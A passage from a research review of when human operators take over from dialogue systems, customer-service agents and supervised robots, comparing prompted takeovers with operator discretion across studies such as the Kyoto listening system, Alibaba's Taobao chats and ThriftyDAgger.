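Even with notes, the first few seconds were difficult. One operator read only the last line before speaking, then read the rest during the following turns. Another couldn't work out what to say, so he blamed a poor signal and asked the user to repeat themselves. Operators apologized for a bad connection and used fillers such as "I see" significantly more often in the ten seconds after a switch than at other times. They also sometimes repeated questions the user had already answered.

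This suggests showing the latest exchange first, with the labelled facts beside it and the full history available below. The machine can also collect some of those facts beforehand, as the aquarium robots near Osaka did by asking visitors what they had liked.

Operators found chat the easiest task to hand over, even though it produced the longest notes. They had the most trouble finding the right words in consultations, and cooperation was least smooth in sales, where a new operator has to continue towards a goal. Longer notes correlated modestly with higher user ratings for consistency and trust, but this doesn't show that the notes caused the higher ratings. Every conversation in the experiment involved more than one operator, so the experiment can't show how much switching harmed the service.

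Taking over from a machine could be easier than this, because software can record every word and might prepare the notes automatically, which Yamashita and Higashinaka planned to try. It could also be harder, because these operators switched on a schedule, while a real system would often bring in an operator after a misunderstanding, when the user is already annoyed.

### Prompts from software agents that can pause

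A software agent that pauses before a payment can usually wait for its user, so it gains little from a second cue that saves 0.3 seconds, and it doesn't need to predict how quickly the user will respond. The pause does need to come before any step that would be hard to undo, such as deleting emails.

The lesson about planned events does carry over. An agent that knows at the start that it will need a login and a card payment can tell the user while they are still there. Otherwise it may stop ten minutes later, after the user has left, leaving the task unfinished.

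The notes from the dialogue experiment are also a good model for what an agent's prompt should show. If an agent stops on the payment page for a flight, the prompt could begin with the latest step, "Selected the 14:10 flight for $412", followed by labelled facts: the budget, the dates, the baggage allowance and the seat, which the user hasn't chosen. If the prompt were only "Your input is needed", the user would have to reconstruct all this from the page, which may not show that the agent ignored a cheaper flight.

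A quick response to an agent's prompt is no better evidence of understanding than a quick response in a car. A user can click "continue" within a second because they have checked the details or because they want to get back to work. But while the agent is paused, it can ask the user to confirm the price or the destination without reducing the safety margin. Such questions try the user's patience, so they make most sense for expensive or irreversible steps.

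While the agent is paused, fares can change, websites can log the user out, and other people can edit shared files. A user who returns after an hour needs to know when the agent last checked the page, and the agent should check it again before acting on the user's answer.

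## What takeovers changed for people talking to a machine

Users hear the result when an operator takes over a conversation, so they can judge whether it helped. At Kyoto University, Kawai, Lala and colleagues first tried a design in which operators decided when to take over, then one in which the system prompted them, and asked users for such judgements (*Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, 2024).

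Their system is an on-screen character that listens while someone talks in Japanese about any subject. If it detects emotion in what the user says, it responds in kind ("That's great!"). Otherwise it picks out a key word and repeats it or asks a question about it. If the speech recogniser can't identify any key word with enough confidence, the character gives a stock reply such as "I see". After five seconds of silence, it encourages the user to continue.

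The operator watches the user on video, listens to the conversation and can read a transcript. The operator clicks a microphone icon to speak through the character in an altered voice, and clicks it again to hand control back. Other buttons make the character laugh or look happy, sad, angry or surprised.

### Operators who stayed silent

In the pilots, operators had to take over when they felt the user was losing interest or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. Users rated the system no better than the fully autonomous version. But a conversation without a takeover is much the same as an autonomous one, so this result may only mean that takeovers were too rare to make a difference.

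Kawai and colleagues suggest three explanations. The operators were new to the system and may not have had time to get used to it. They may have thought it rude to interrupt. Or they may have been unable to judge when to step in, although the researchers had assumed people would be good at this.

A long silence is easy to notice, so poor judgement is unlikely to explain why operators did nothing during one. A later study also suggests that people who misjudge the moment tend to act too early. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 109 people chose when an assistant should speak in a group chat. About 54% of their choices fell within a range that at least one other person had judged suitable, 40% came before it, and only about 6% came after it. The language models in the study did slightly worse, with 51% in the range and 46% too early.

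People are therefore not very good at choosing the moment, but they usually make the opposite error from the one in Kyoto. This makes reluctance to interrupt a more likely cause of the Kyoto error, though marking a place in a chat is very different from breaking into a live conversation.

### Four rules and a reason on the screen

Kawai and colleagues then added prompts. The system asked the operator to take over when:

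- the user had been silent for more than four seconds
- two user turns in a row were shorter than 20 speech sounds
- the character had given three stock replies in a row
- none of the character's last four replies had expressed a feeling or asked about what the user had said

Like the rules for the station robot, these rules treat silence and repetition as signs of trouble. Suppose the character asks what the user ate, and the user answers "Pasta carbonara" and then "It was fine". Kawai and colleagues would take such short answers as a sign that the character's questions were not interesting enough. The last two rules detect a listener that has become monotonous, often because the speech recogniser is working poorly.

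Each prompt showed the operator which rule had triggered it, or two rules if several applied. The researchers preferred simple rules to a trained model because they wanted operators to understand the reason for every prompt. They chose the limits by testing them on recordings of earlier conversations. Most recordings met at least one condition, but not so often that an operator would have done most of the talking.

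The dialogue software was otherwise unchanged and spoke after five seconds of silence, so under the silence rule the operator had only about one second after the prompt to speak first.

### The experiment with prompts

Three groups of 20 students each had eight-minute conversations. One group talked to the autonomous system, and another to an operator who spoke through the character throughout. For the third group, an operator could take over only after a prompt and was told to say something short and hand control back. Afterwards, the students answered 19 questions on a seven-point scale, and the researchers combined 18 of the answers into five measures: naturalness, satisfaction, timing, empathy and interest.

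The full-time operator scored highest on all five measures. Prompted takeovers scored higher on average than full autonomy on each, but the difference was statistically significant only for empathy and interest. Most of the improvement came from fewer very low ratings, particularly for empathy. The most satisfied users rated the two systems similarly.

The operator achieved this while speaking for an average of only 18.5 seconds per conversation, or about 4% of the time. Conversations had a median of 4.5 takeovers, ranging from 0 to 14, and the operator spoke for about three seconds per takeover.

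Some of the benefit may have come from users knowing a person was listening. The researchers told everyone in the prompted group that an operator could step in, and four of the 20 users never experienced a takeover. The measures that improved include whether the character listened intently and showed interest, the impressions a human audience would be most likely to change.

Of the 16 users who experienced takeovers, 12 agreed that the takeovers improved the conversation and 3 disagreed. Ten thought the timing was appropriate and 4 did not. Eleven were happy with the number of takeovers, 3 thought there were too many, and 2 wanted more.

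Users who experienced more takeovers gave slightly lower ratings. The correlation was −0.32 for satisfaction and between −0.08 and −0.12 for the other four measures. None of these correlations is statistically significant, because with only 20 people a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction. The true value for satisfaction could plausibly be anywhere from −0.67 to 0.14.

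Kawai and colleagues conclude that the number of takeovers had little influence on users' impressions. But the rules produce more prompts when a conversation is going badly, and users in those conversations might have given lower ratings even if every takeover had helped. The correlations therefore can't isolate the effect of the takeovers.

### The missing comparison

Kawai and colleagues also conclude that letting operators intervene whenever they like is undesirable and that the system should decide when they intervene. The main experiment could not test this because no group of operators chose when to take over. The evidence against operator discretion comes from the pilots, which differed from the experiment in several other ways.

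The pilots used several operators who were new to the task. In the experiment, one operator served the whole prompted group, knew the purpose of the study and had instructions to act on prompts. Practice or firmer instructions might have made the pilot operators more active without prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the results may also depend on that one operator's skill at rescuing conversations.

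The experiment did not test a combined design either. If a user gave long answers in a bored voice, there might be no rule that applied, and the operator then had to keep listening. Kawai and colleagues expect that tone of voice and gaze would reveal some of this loss of interest. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (2024) proposes a related trigger, based on differences in how people speak to autonomous systems and to systems run by an operator.

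The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that prompted takeovers can make an autonomous listener seem more attentive, but much weaker evidence that prompting operators works better than letting them decide when to take over.

### Operators with a planned part in the conversation

Operators took over much more readily in the aquarium trial near Osaka, where stepping in was a routine part of their job. After each round of questions to a visitor, the robots sent the operator three souvenir suggestions. The operator chose one and decided when to join the conversation, but if a time limit passed first, the robots continued alone.

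On the days with an operator, Sakai and colleagues recorded 366 completed conversations, and the operator joined 286 of them (78%). The recommendation came after an average of 104 seconds, compared with 203 when the robots worked alone, so operators usually didn't wait for the robots to finish their questions. Unlike the Kyoto operators, they also didn't have to judge whether anything was wrong.

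Each booth had two robots, which introduced the recommendation with a short exchange. For example, the first might say it was glad that the visitor liked white tigers, then ask the second to suggest something suitable. The operator spoke through the second robot, so the exchange gave the operator an opening and a brief reminder of what the visitor had said. The operator could also press a button to make the first robot ask a question, such as how much the souvenir cost.

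The analysis covered 391 participants, 178 with an operator and 213 without. Those with an operator had a greater desire to buy the souvenir and were more willing to recommend the robots to a friend. The researchers found no significant effect on satisfaction, naturalness, intrusiveness or how well the robots seemed to understand.

Willingness to recommend improved in the same pattern as the ratings in Kyoto. On a scale from 0 to 10, fewer people gave a score of 6 or below and more gave a 7 or 8, but scores of 9 or 10 did not clearly increase. In both studies, human help seems to have prevented poor experiences more than it created excellent ones.

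The comparison was not fully random, because the researchers switched a conversation to the autonomous condition when the operator couldn't manage it. The autonomous group may therefore include a disproportionate number of conversations from busy periods. Visitors without an operator also heard the two robots' introductory exchange, so the trial can't show whether that exchange made takeovers smoother.

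### Conversations run by language models

The Kyoto and Osaka systems relied on templates, which made them easier for an operator to improve on. In *Construction and Evaluation of Sales and Educational Dialogue Systems in Parallel Conversations*, Mochizuki, Yamashita and colleagues used a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to sell smartphones and teach short lessons by text. They compared conversations in which an operator wrote every message with others in which the system wrote half. Users rated the shared conversations higher on four of five questions about sales and eight of ten about teaching.

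Only 20 people took part in the sales comparison and 17 in the teaching one. The split was fixed in advance, so nobody had to detect trouble. Even so, a full-time human, clearly the best option in Kyoto, may not be the best when the machine can write good replies itself.

An operator might add more late in a conversation than early on. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people rated the model's responses and the human ones about equally on average for five of six qualities. But ratings of the model's responses fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of the human responses rose slightly.

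Other researchers have studied one operator supervising several conversations, as Kawahara and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Simultaneous Job Interview System Using Multiple Semi-autonomous Agents*, by Kawai, Muraki and colleagues in the Kyoto group, applies this arrangement to job interviews. Its software scores responses and extracts key words to help one interviewer follow several applicants.

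*複数人同時対話における引継ぎのための抽象型の対話形式の対話要約の実証* (Yamashita, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2026), a study of summaries for operators, describes a large trial of this arrangement with a language model at the same aquarium over 28 days in late 2024. One operator at a time watched either four or six robots that used GPT-4o to guide visitors. The operators practised beforehand and had a list of reasons to intervene: a question the robot couldn't answer, a stalled conversation, a mistake, or a visitor who gestured or held something up. They decided for themselves when one of these applied, and took over 654 times.

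These operators weren't too reluctant to act, which suggests that practice and explicit instructions can help even without prompts. But they took over 315 times in 14 days with four robots and 339 times in 14 days with six, so takeovers per robot fell by about 28%. They may have missed more problems when they had more robots to watch. The extra robots may also have had fewer visitors, and the paper doesn't report how many problems went unnoticed.

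The best kind of summary also depended on the number of robots. Operators found an ordinary prose summary most useful with four robots, but with six they preferred a summary written as a shortened conversation, which they also found less frustrating. Operators thought visitors were more satisfied when they used the better format, but the researchers didn't ask the visitors.

A person who can step in at any time may feel obliged to keep listening. In *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf*, Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara (2025) studied 18 pairs of people on voice calls. One person in each pair also had to do arithmetic, and a software agent could speak for them using recordings of their own voice. The agent used a language model to choose its replies, and the screen changed colour when the agent couldn't find a suitable one.

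When the agent ran the conversation alone, users did better at the arithmetic but worried about losing control. When users could also join in, they lost much of this gain because they were checking that the agent said what they would have said. Their partners' ratings of the conversation did not fall significantly in either case, although a study of 18 pairs could easily miss a small effect.

### Prompted and unprompted takeovers in customer service

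A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba compares the two kinds of takeover more directly. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied text chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. They randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise a language-model agent on standard problems while handling other chats themselves. Another 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

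In this combined design, one program monitored chats for requests beyond the agent's abilities and another for signs of frustration, and either could transfer the chat to the worker. Workers could also take over whenever they expected trouble. They were paid the same for a chat whether or not they took it over, so stepping in early meant extra work for no extra pay. They still started 1,362 of the 7,195 takeovers in the analysis (19%).

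The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from these, with the paper's logarithmic estimates of length converted to percentages.

| What led to the takeover | Chats | Length | Customers who returned with the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a technical problem | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
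| Prompt for frustration | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Customers were clearly more likely to return, by about nine percentage points, when workers stepped in unprompted than when they responded to a prompt about frustration. The 0.40 advantage in ratings could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 0.50. But prompts for technical problems preserved ratings better than workers' own decisions did.

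Wang and colleagues think timing matters more than who starts the takeover. Frustration prompts usually came late in a chat, when the customer was already annoyed. Judging by the published averages, the agent had exchanged about seven rounds of messages before a frustration prompt, about three before a technical prompt, and about four before an unprompted takeover.

Workers also made less effort after frustration prompts. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after the other kinds of takeover, and were less likely to offer explanations or follow up without being asked. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought these chats could no longer be saved. Workers made similar efforts after technical prompts and unprompted takeovers, so the prompt itself did not seem to discourage them.

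The researchers could match chats only on how they began, such as the type of problem and the tone of the first message. A chat that later turned angry may have been paired with one that stayed calm, so some of the 0.93-point loss probably reflects difficult customers rather than late takeovers. Workers may also have chosen chats they thought they could save. The evidence for the agent's overall effect is stronger because workers were assigned at random. Ratings for the standard problems fell by 0.41, with no clear change in how many customers returned. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose by 0.09, perhaps because they had more attention to give them.

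Customers also gave low ratings when nobody took over, even though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's style of communication. If they are right, customers disliked dealing with the agent even though it had solved their problem, so a better takeover trigger could not have caught these cases.

A more recent customer-support agent shows a similar gap between solving problems and pleasing customers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that the agent handled 80.8% of conversations without an operator during four weeks of monitoring in 2026, compared with 63.3% for a procedural bot. The agent also had fewer customers return within 24 hours (21.9% compared with 25.6%), but its average satisfaction score was slightly lower (4.38 compared with 4.45).

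The share of conversations that needed an operator fell by almost half, but operators' time per conversation fell by only a third, from 110 to 72 seconds. If these averages cover all conversations, those that reached an operator took about 376 seconds of operator time on average, up from 299. The agent may be resolving the easier cases and leaving operators with the harder ones.

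## What supervised robots achieved with and without prompts

In several robot experiments, the same people supervised machines both with and without prompts, a comparison the Kyoto study lacked. These experiments also measured results directly, such as tasks completed or ground explored.

### Three robots and a card game

In 2021, Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger, their trigger based on novelty and risk, with ten people aged 18 to 37, some of whom had no robotics experience. Each person supervised three simulated robot arms threading rings over cylinders, and tried four methods of deciding when to take over, in random order. Under human-gated DAgger, they watched videos of all three robots and took over at their own discretion. Under SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, the system decided when a robot needed their help.

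In the prompted sessions, participants played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. When a chime sounded, they had to switch from the game to the control screen and steer the robot from the keyboard. Robots that needed help at the same time waited in a queue. Once the queue was empty, the control screen went black and participants returned to the cards, so they could take over a robot only when prompted.

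Each session lasted 350 time steps, and a robot could take one action per step. The table shows the averages.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found | Steps each robot spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | no game | not reported |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 38 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 37 |
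| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 26 |

People completed 80% more tasks when ThriftyDAgger prompted them to take over than when they decided for themselves, and they took over less often. LazyDAgger only matched operator discretion, and SafeDAgger did worse. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, ThriftyDAgger's lead over discretion is 4.7 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. SafeDAgger's deficit of 2.2 standard errors is less certain with ten participants.

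SafeDAgger called people often, for takeovers of about 11 actions each, compared with 23 for ThriftyDAgger. Participants felt that it kept asking for help in very similar situations. This may partly reflect its settings, and a less sensitive SafeDAgger might have done better. Hoque and colleagues used a threshold that SafeDAgger's inventors had recommended, which marked about 20% of states as unsafe, whereas they tuned LazyDAgger's thresholds themselves and gave ThriftyDAgger a budget of 1%.

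### How people used their attention

Participants did not play the card game in the discretionary sessions, because they had to watch all three robots. They could therefore give the robots their full attention, which makes ThriftyDAgger's lead more impressive. But the study did not measure how many tasks people would have completed if they had decided for themselves when to take over while also playing cards.

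This difference also hides how much less attention LazyDAgger needed. Its sessions took about 610 seconds, of which people spent 415 steering robots and had 194 left for cards. The discretionary sessions took 793 seconds, all spent watching or steering. LazyDAgger thus completed the same number of tasks with about half the attention. Part of that gap arose because the computer took longer to draw three robots at once. If the discretionary sessions had run as fast as the others, LazyDAgger would still have needed a third less attention, but SafeDAgger would have completed fewer tasks per minute of attention than discretion.

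Free time also explains much of the difference in card scores. With ThriftyDAgger, people had 260 seconds for cards and found 7.6 pairs a minute, compared with about 6.5 with either of the other triggers. At LazyDAgger's rate, they would have found 28 pairs in that time instead of 33. Fewer interruptions may account for the other five pairs.

It is less clear why people completed so few tasks when they chose when to take over. They may have noticed trouble late, since a robot in difficulty keeps moving until somebody intervenes, whereas one that has requested help stops and waits. The robots took more actions on their own when people chose than with ThriftyDAgger (834 versus 793) but finished fewer tasks, so some of those actions were probably wasted. People may also have handed control back too early, which ThriftyDAgger's strict handback rule prevented.

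The simulator probably made prompts look slightly better than they would in practice. A real robot would lose time while the person in control put down the cards and switched screens, but the simulator paused the ring task until that person pressed a key, so the delay would not have used any of the 350 steps.

Participants rated the mental demand and frustration of each arrangement on scales from 1 to 5. Both were lower with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger or discretion, though the paper shows the averages only in a chart. Hoque and colleagues attribute the frustration with SafeDAgger to interruptions that kept people from making progress in the card game. Under discretion, participants' only job was to keep track of three robots, but they found this cumbersome and harder than playing cards and answering well-chosen prompts. Participants gave all their ratings after trying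 all four arrangements, so their memory of how well the robots had done may have influenced the scores.

### One robot with a constant second task

The 2026 experiment with the Spot robot avoids the problem with the card game, because participants had to check pictures of detected objects throughout all three sessions. Jiang and colleagues recruited 20 people, most of them novices. Each supervised the robot for ten minutes without alerts, ten with alerts from fixed rules, and ten with alerts from the trained trigger, in random order.

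| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Trained trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Successful alerts | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Rated usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

The robot explored 19% more ground with the trained trigger than without alerts, and 14% more than with the fixed rules. Workload was also lower than in either of those conditions. All of these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trained trigger also issued significantly fewer alerts and had a higher success rate, though the evidence for these two differences was weaker. Recovery time, trust and usefulness did not differ significantly.

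The paper doesn't report a statistical test comparing fixed-rule alerts with no alerts, so the 5% gain in area and the 7.8-point drop in workload could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that ordinary alerts are better than none.

If those differences are real, they suggest that alerts help the operator and the robot in different ways. The fixed rules brought about two-thirds of the total reduction in workload, but only a quarter of the gain in area. Even a crude alert may spare people from constantly checking the map, while the robot may benefit mainly when the alert is well timed. Participants reported trouble dividing their attention and said alerts helped most when they were busy with the pictures, which fits the first part of this explanation. One wrote, "Great to have assistance while I was verifying objects".

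Jiang and colleagues counted an alert as successful if the operator intervened and the robot then made progress before the next alert or the end of the session. Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session with the fixed rules, and seven successful and four unsuccessful with the trained trigger. The trained trigger mainly reduced unsuccessful alerts and did not produce more successful interventions, so the extra ground must have come from interventions that helped more, or from losing less time to needless ones.

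The definition of success also favours a trigger that prompts less often, because the robot has more time to make progress before the next alert. The average gap between alerts was about 35 seconds with the fixed rules and 56 seconds with the trained trigger.

Recovery time has a different weakness because it is measured from the alert. The system waits more than 12 seconds before alerting the operator to a stuck robot, and recovery time excludes that wait. Sessions without alerts also have no equivalent measure. The results therefore can't show how much sooner operators helped a stuck robot when the system alerted them.

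Participants rated the two kinds of alert almost equally useful, even though one led to far fewer wasted interventions. Trust was slightly higher with the fixed rules, which Jiang and colleagues suggest was because people could easily see what set these alerts off, such as the robot stopping. This small difference may be due to chance, but designers evidently can't rely on users' ratings to judge which trigger works better.

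The paper reports no results for the picture-checking task, so it is unclear whether operators helped the robot explore more by neglecting the pictures or whether alerts left them more time for both jobs. The ThriftyDAgger study gives better evidence on this point because it reports the number of card pairs.

### Whether people could act without an alert

The two experiments probably compared different designs. In the ThriftyDAgger study, people in the prompted sessions were told to play cards until a robot requested help. In the Spot study, people could use the same map to place waypoints in every session. The researchers described nothing that would have stopped people from helping the robot before an alert.

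The paper doesn't say outright that participants could take over without an alert during the alert sessions. If they could, as seems likely, those sessions combined prompts with discretion, and an operator could still rescue the robot when the trigger missed a problem. In that case, the experiment shows that adding good prompts improves on discretion alone, but not that prompts could replace discretion.

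Jiang and colleagues don't report how many waypoints operators placed without an alert. A falling number might mean that the trigger had caught the problems in time, or that operators had stopped watching for them. The count alone would not show which, but comparing outcomes after missed problems with outcomes in the sessions without alerts might.

Chiou and colleagues compared operator discretion with their mixed-initiative design, in which the software can also switch between manual and autonomous driving. Operators either steered a robot with a joypad or set a destination and let it drive there, while also doing a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. With a simulated robot, operators navigated better, did better at the second task and had a lower workload under the mixed-initiative design.

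This is further evidence that an operator who has other work to do benefits from a system that shares the decision. But it doesn't show that a prompt would have been enough, since the software itself changed the controls.

### More robots to watch

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) varied the number of robots and whether warnings appeared. Twenty-two people, mostly students, supervised three or six simulated robots that followed snake-like paths across a map. Every five seconds, one robot strayed from its path. Six seconds later, if nobody had intervened, it either corrected itself or stopped.

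Participants could redirect a robot at any time by selecting it from a list and clicking on its path. In half the sessions, an orange icon in the list also marked each robot that had strayed, so these sessions combined discretion with prompts. In the other half, participants relied on their own discretion until a robot stopped, when a red icon appeared in the list. Each session lasted two and a half minutes.

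| Benefit of the orange warnings | Three robots | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
| Faster redirection of a straying robot | 1.0 s | 2.1 s |
| Fewer stopped robots per session | 0.5 (not significant) | 1.5 |
| Less total time off the path | 9 s (not significant) | 20 s |
| Extra points in the game | 61 (not significant) | 172 |

Warnings made more difference with six robots. The rate of trouble was kept the same in both conditions, so the larger effect probably came from people having more places to look rather than more repairs to make. Participants also found it less exhausting to locate important information when they had warnings.

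The extra 172 points were still a modest practical gain, about 2% of the 9,000-point maximum that six robots would have earned if they had never left their paths. The warnings also marked every straying robot and no others. A real trigger with misses and false alarms would probably help less.

Bahodi and colleagues excluded from their analysis one of the 22 participants, who preferred to watch and never redirected a straying robot. This makes it easier to measure the effect of warnings on people who took part as intended, but designers also have to consider the risk that an operator will choose not to act.

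Alarms sped up the response to faults in the six simulated rescue robots that Lewis and colleagues describe, but did not improve the search. One reason may be that the time saved was small compared with the whole task. Showing all the faults cut the robots' combined waiting time by 277 seconds, about 5% of the 5,400 seconds that six robots work in 15 minutes. Operators also still had to steer each faulty robot to its next waypoint by hand.

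The alarms may also have made it harder to keep track of where each robot was. After selecting a robot that had a victim in view, participants took 17.6 seconds to mark the victim on the map when they could see all the alarms, compared with 14.9 seconds without alarms. Lewis and colleagues treat this interval as a sign of situation awareness, because the operator has to work out where the robot is and which way it is facing. The evidence is weak, since a test across all three alarm conditions found no overall effect. Still, an operator who goes from one alarm to the next may form a poorer picture of the building than one who checks every robot.

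### What a prompt can't do for a novice

An operator who is alerted when to help may still help poorly. The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues shows how much the quality of help depends on experience. Its 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. Each watched the same four recorded missions with no second task and could place one waypoint in each. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

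Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who waited until the robot was nearer failure and so gave it more chance to free itself. The robot explored more ground after interventions by intermediate and experienced operators than it did alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference. In one mission, novices and intermediate operators directed the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognizing the difficulty.

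A prompt might have corrected the novices' timing, but it would not have improved their choice of waypoint. This may be one reason more than a third of the trained trigger's alerts in the Spot study did not succeed. Inexperienced operators might benefit more from an alert that also suggested a route than from one that came a few seconds earlier, though neither study tested this.

In another mission, the robot covered more ground alone than with help from any of the groups. It did well until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored, and only a few people noticed and corrected this. Others had already used their single intervention, before the robot was in serious trouble. A trigger could help here by not prompting operators early, provided that they took the lack of a prompt as a reason to wait.

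People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they needed this support. Among the 19 who answered, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, close to the 6.8 from experienced operators. Intermediate operators rated theirs at 4.2, though their interventions were more useful than the novices'. A system that prompted only people who felt unsure would therefore have missed many novices.

Most participants preferred the robot to request help. This preference seemed strongest among novices, while experienced operators were more willing to act without being asked, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results on timing and area also need some caution because there were only five experienced operators, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four missions as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

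### Comparing workload, fleet size and triggers

The table compares each kind of prompt with operator discretion in the same experiment. The changes in output are not directly comparable across experiments, because they measured different things.

| Study and type of prompt | Robots | Operator's other work | Change in output | Change in workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues, SafeDAgger | 3 | Card game, with prompts only | 41% fewer tasks | Similarly high |
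| Hoque and colleagues, LazyDAgger | 3 | Card game, with prompts only | None | Lower |
| Hoque and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger | 3 | Card game, with prompts only | 80% more tasks | Lower |
| Jiang and colleagues, fixed rules | 1 | Checking pictures | 5% more area (no test reported) | 7.8 points lower (no test reported) |
| Jiang and colleagues, trained trigger | 1 | Checking pictures | 19% more area | 12.1 points lower |
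| Bahodi and colleagues, warning icons | 6 | None | 2% of maximum points | Lower |
| Lewis and colleagues, all alarms | 6 | Finding victims | No clear change | No clear change |

The number of robots matters within Bahodi's experiment, but it doesn't explain the differences between studies. Prompts produced a larger gain with one Spot robot than with six simulated robots, probably because checking pictures kept distracting the Spot operator. Prompts can therefore be worthwhile even with one robot if its operator has other work.

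Operator skill is harder to compare because the user studies relied heavily on inexperienced operators. None of the participants in the rescue experiment had controlled robots before, and the only experts who tried the trained Spot trigger were simulated. A real expert might need fewer reminders or benefit more from each one by placing a better waypoint.

The quality of the trigger seems to matter at least as much as the operator's workload. Simple alarms and fixed rules produced small or uncertain gains in output, and SafeDAgger reduced output. The two large gains came from ThriftyDAgger and the trained Spot trigger, both tested by the teams that designed them. Jiang's team tuned the competing fixed rules in simulation before the comparison, which makes their result more convincing than a comparison with untuned rules would be.
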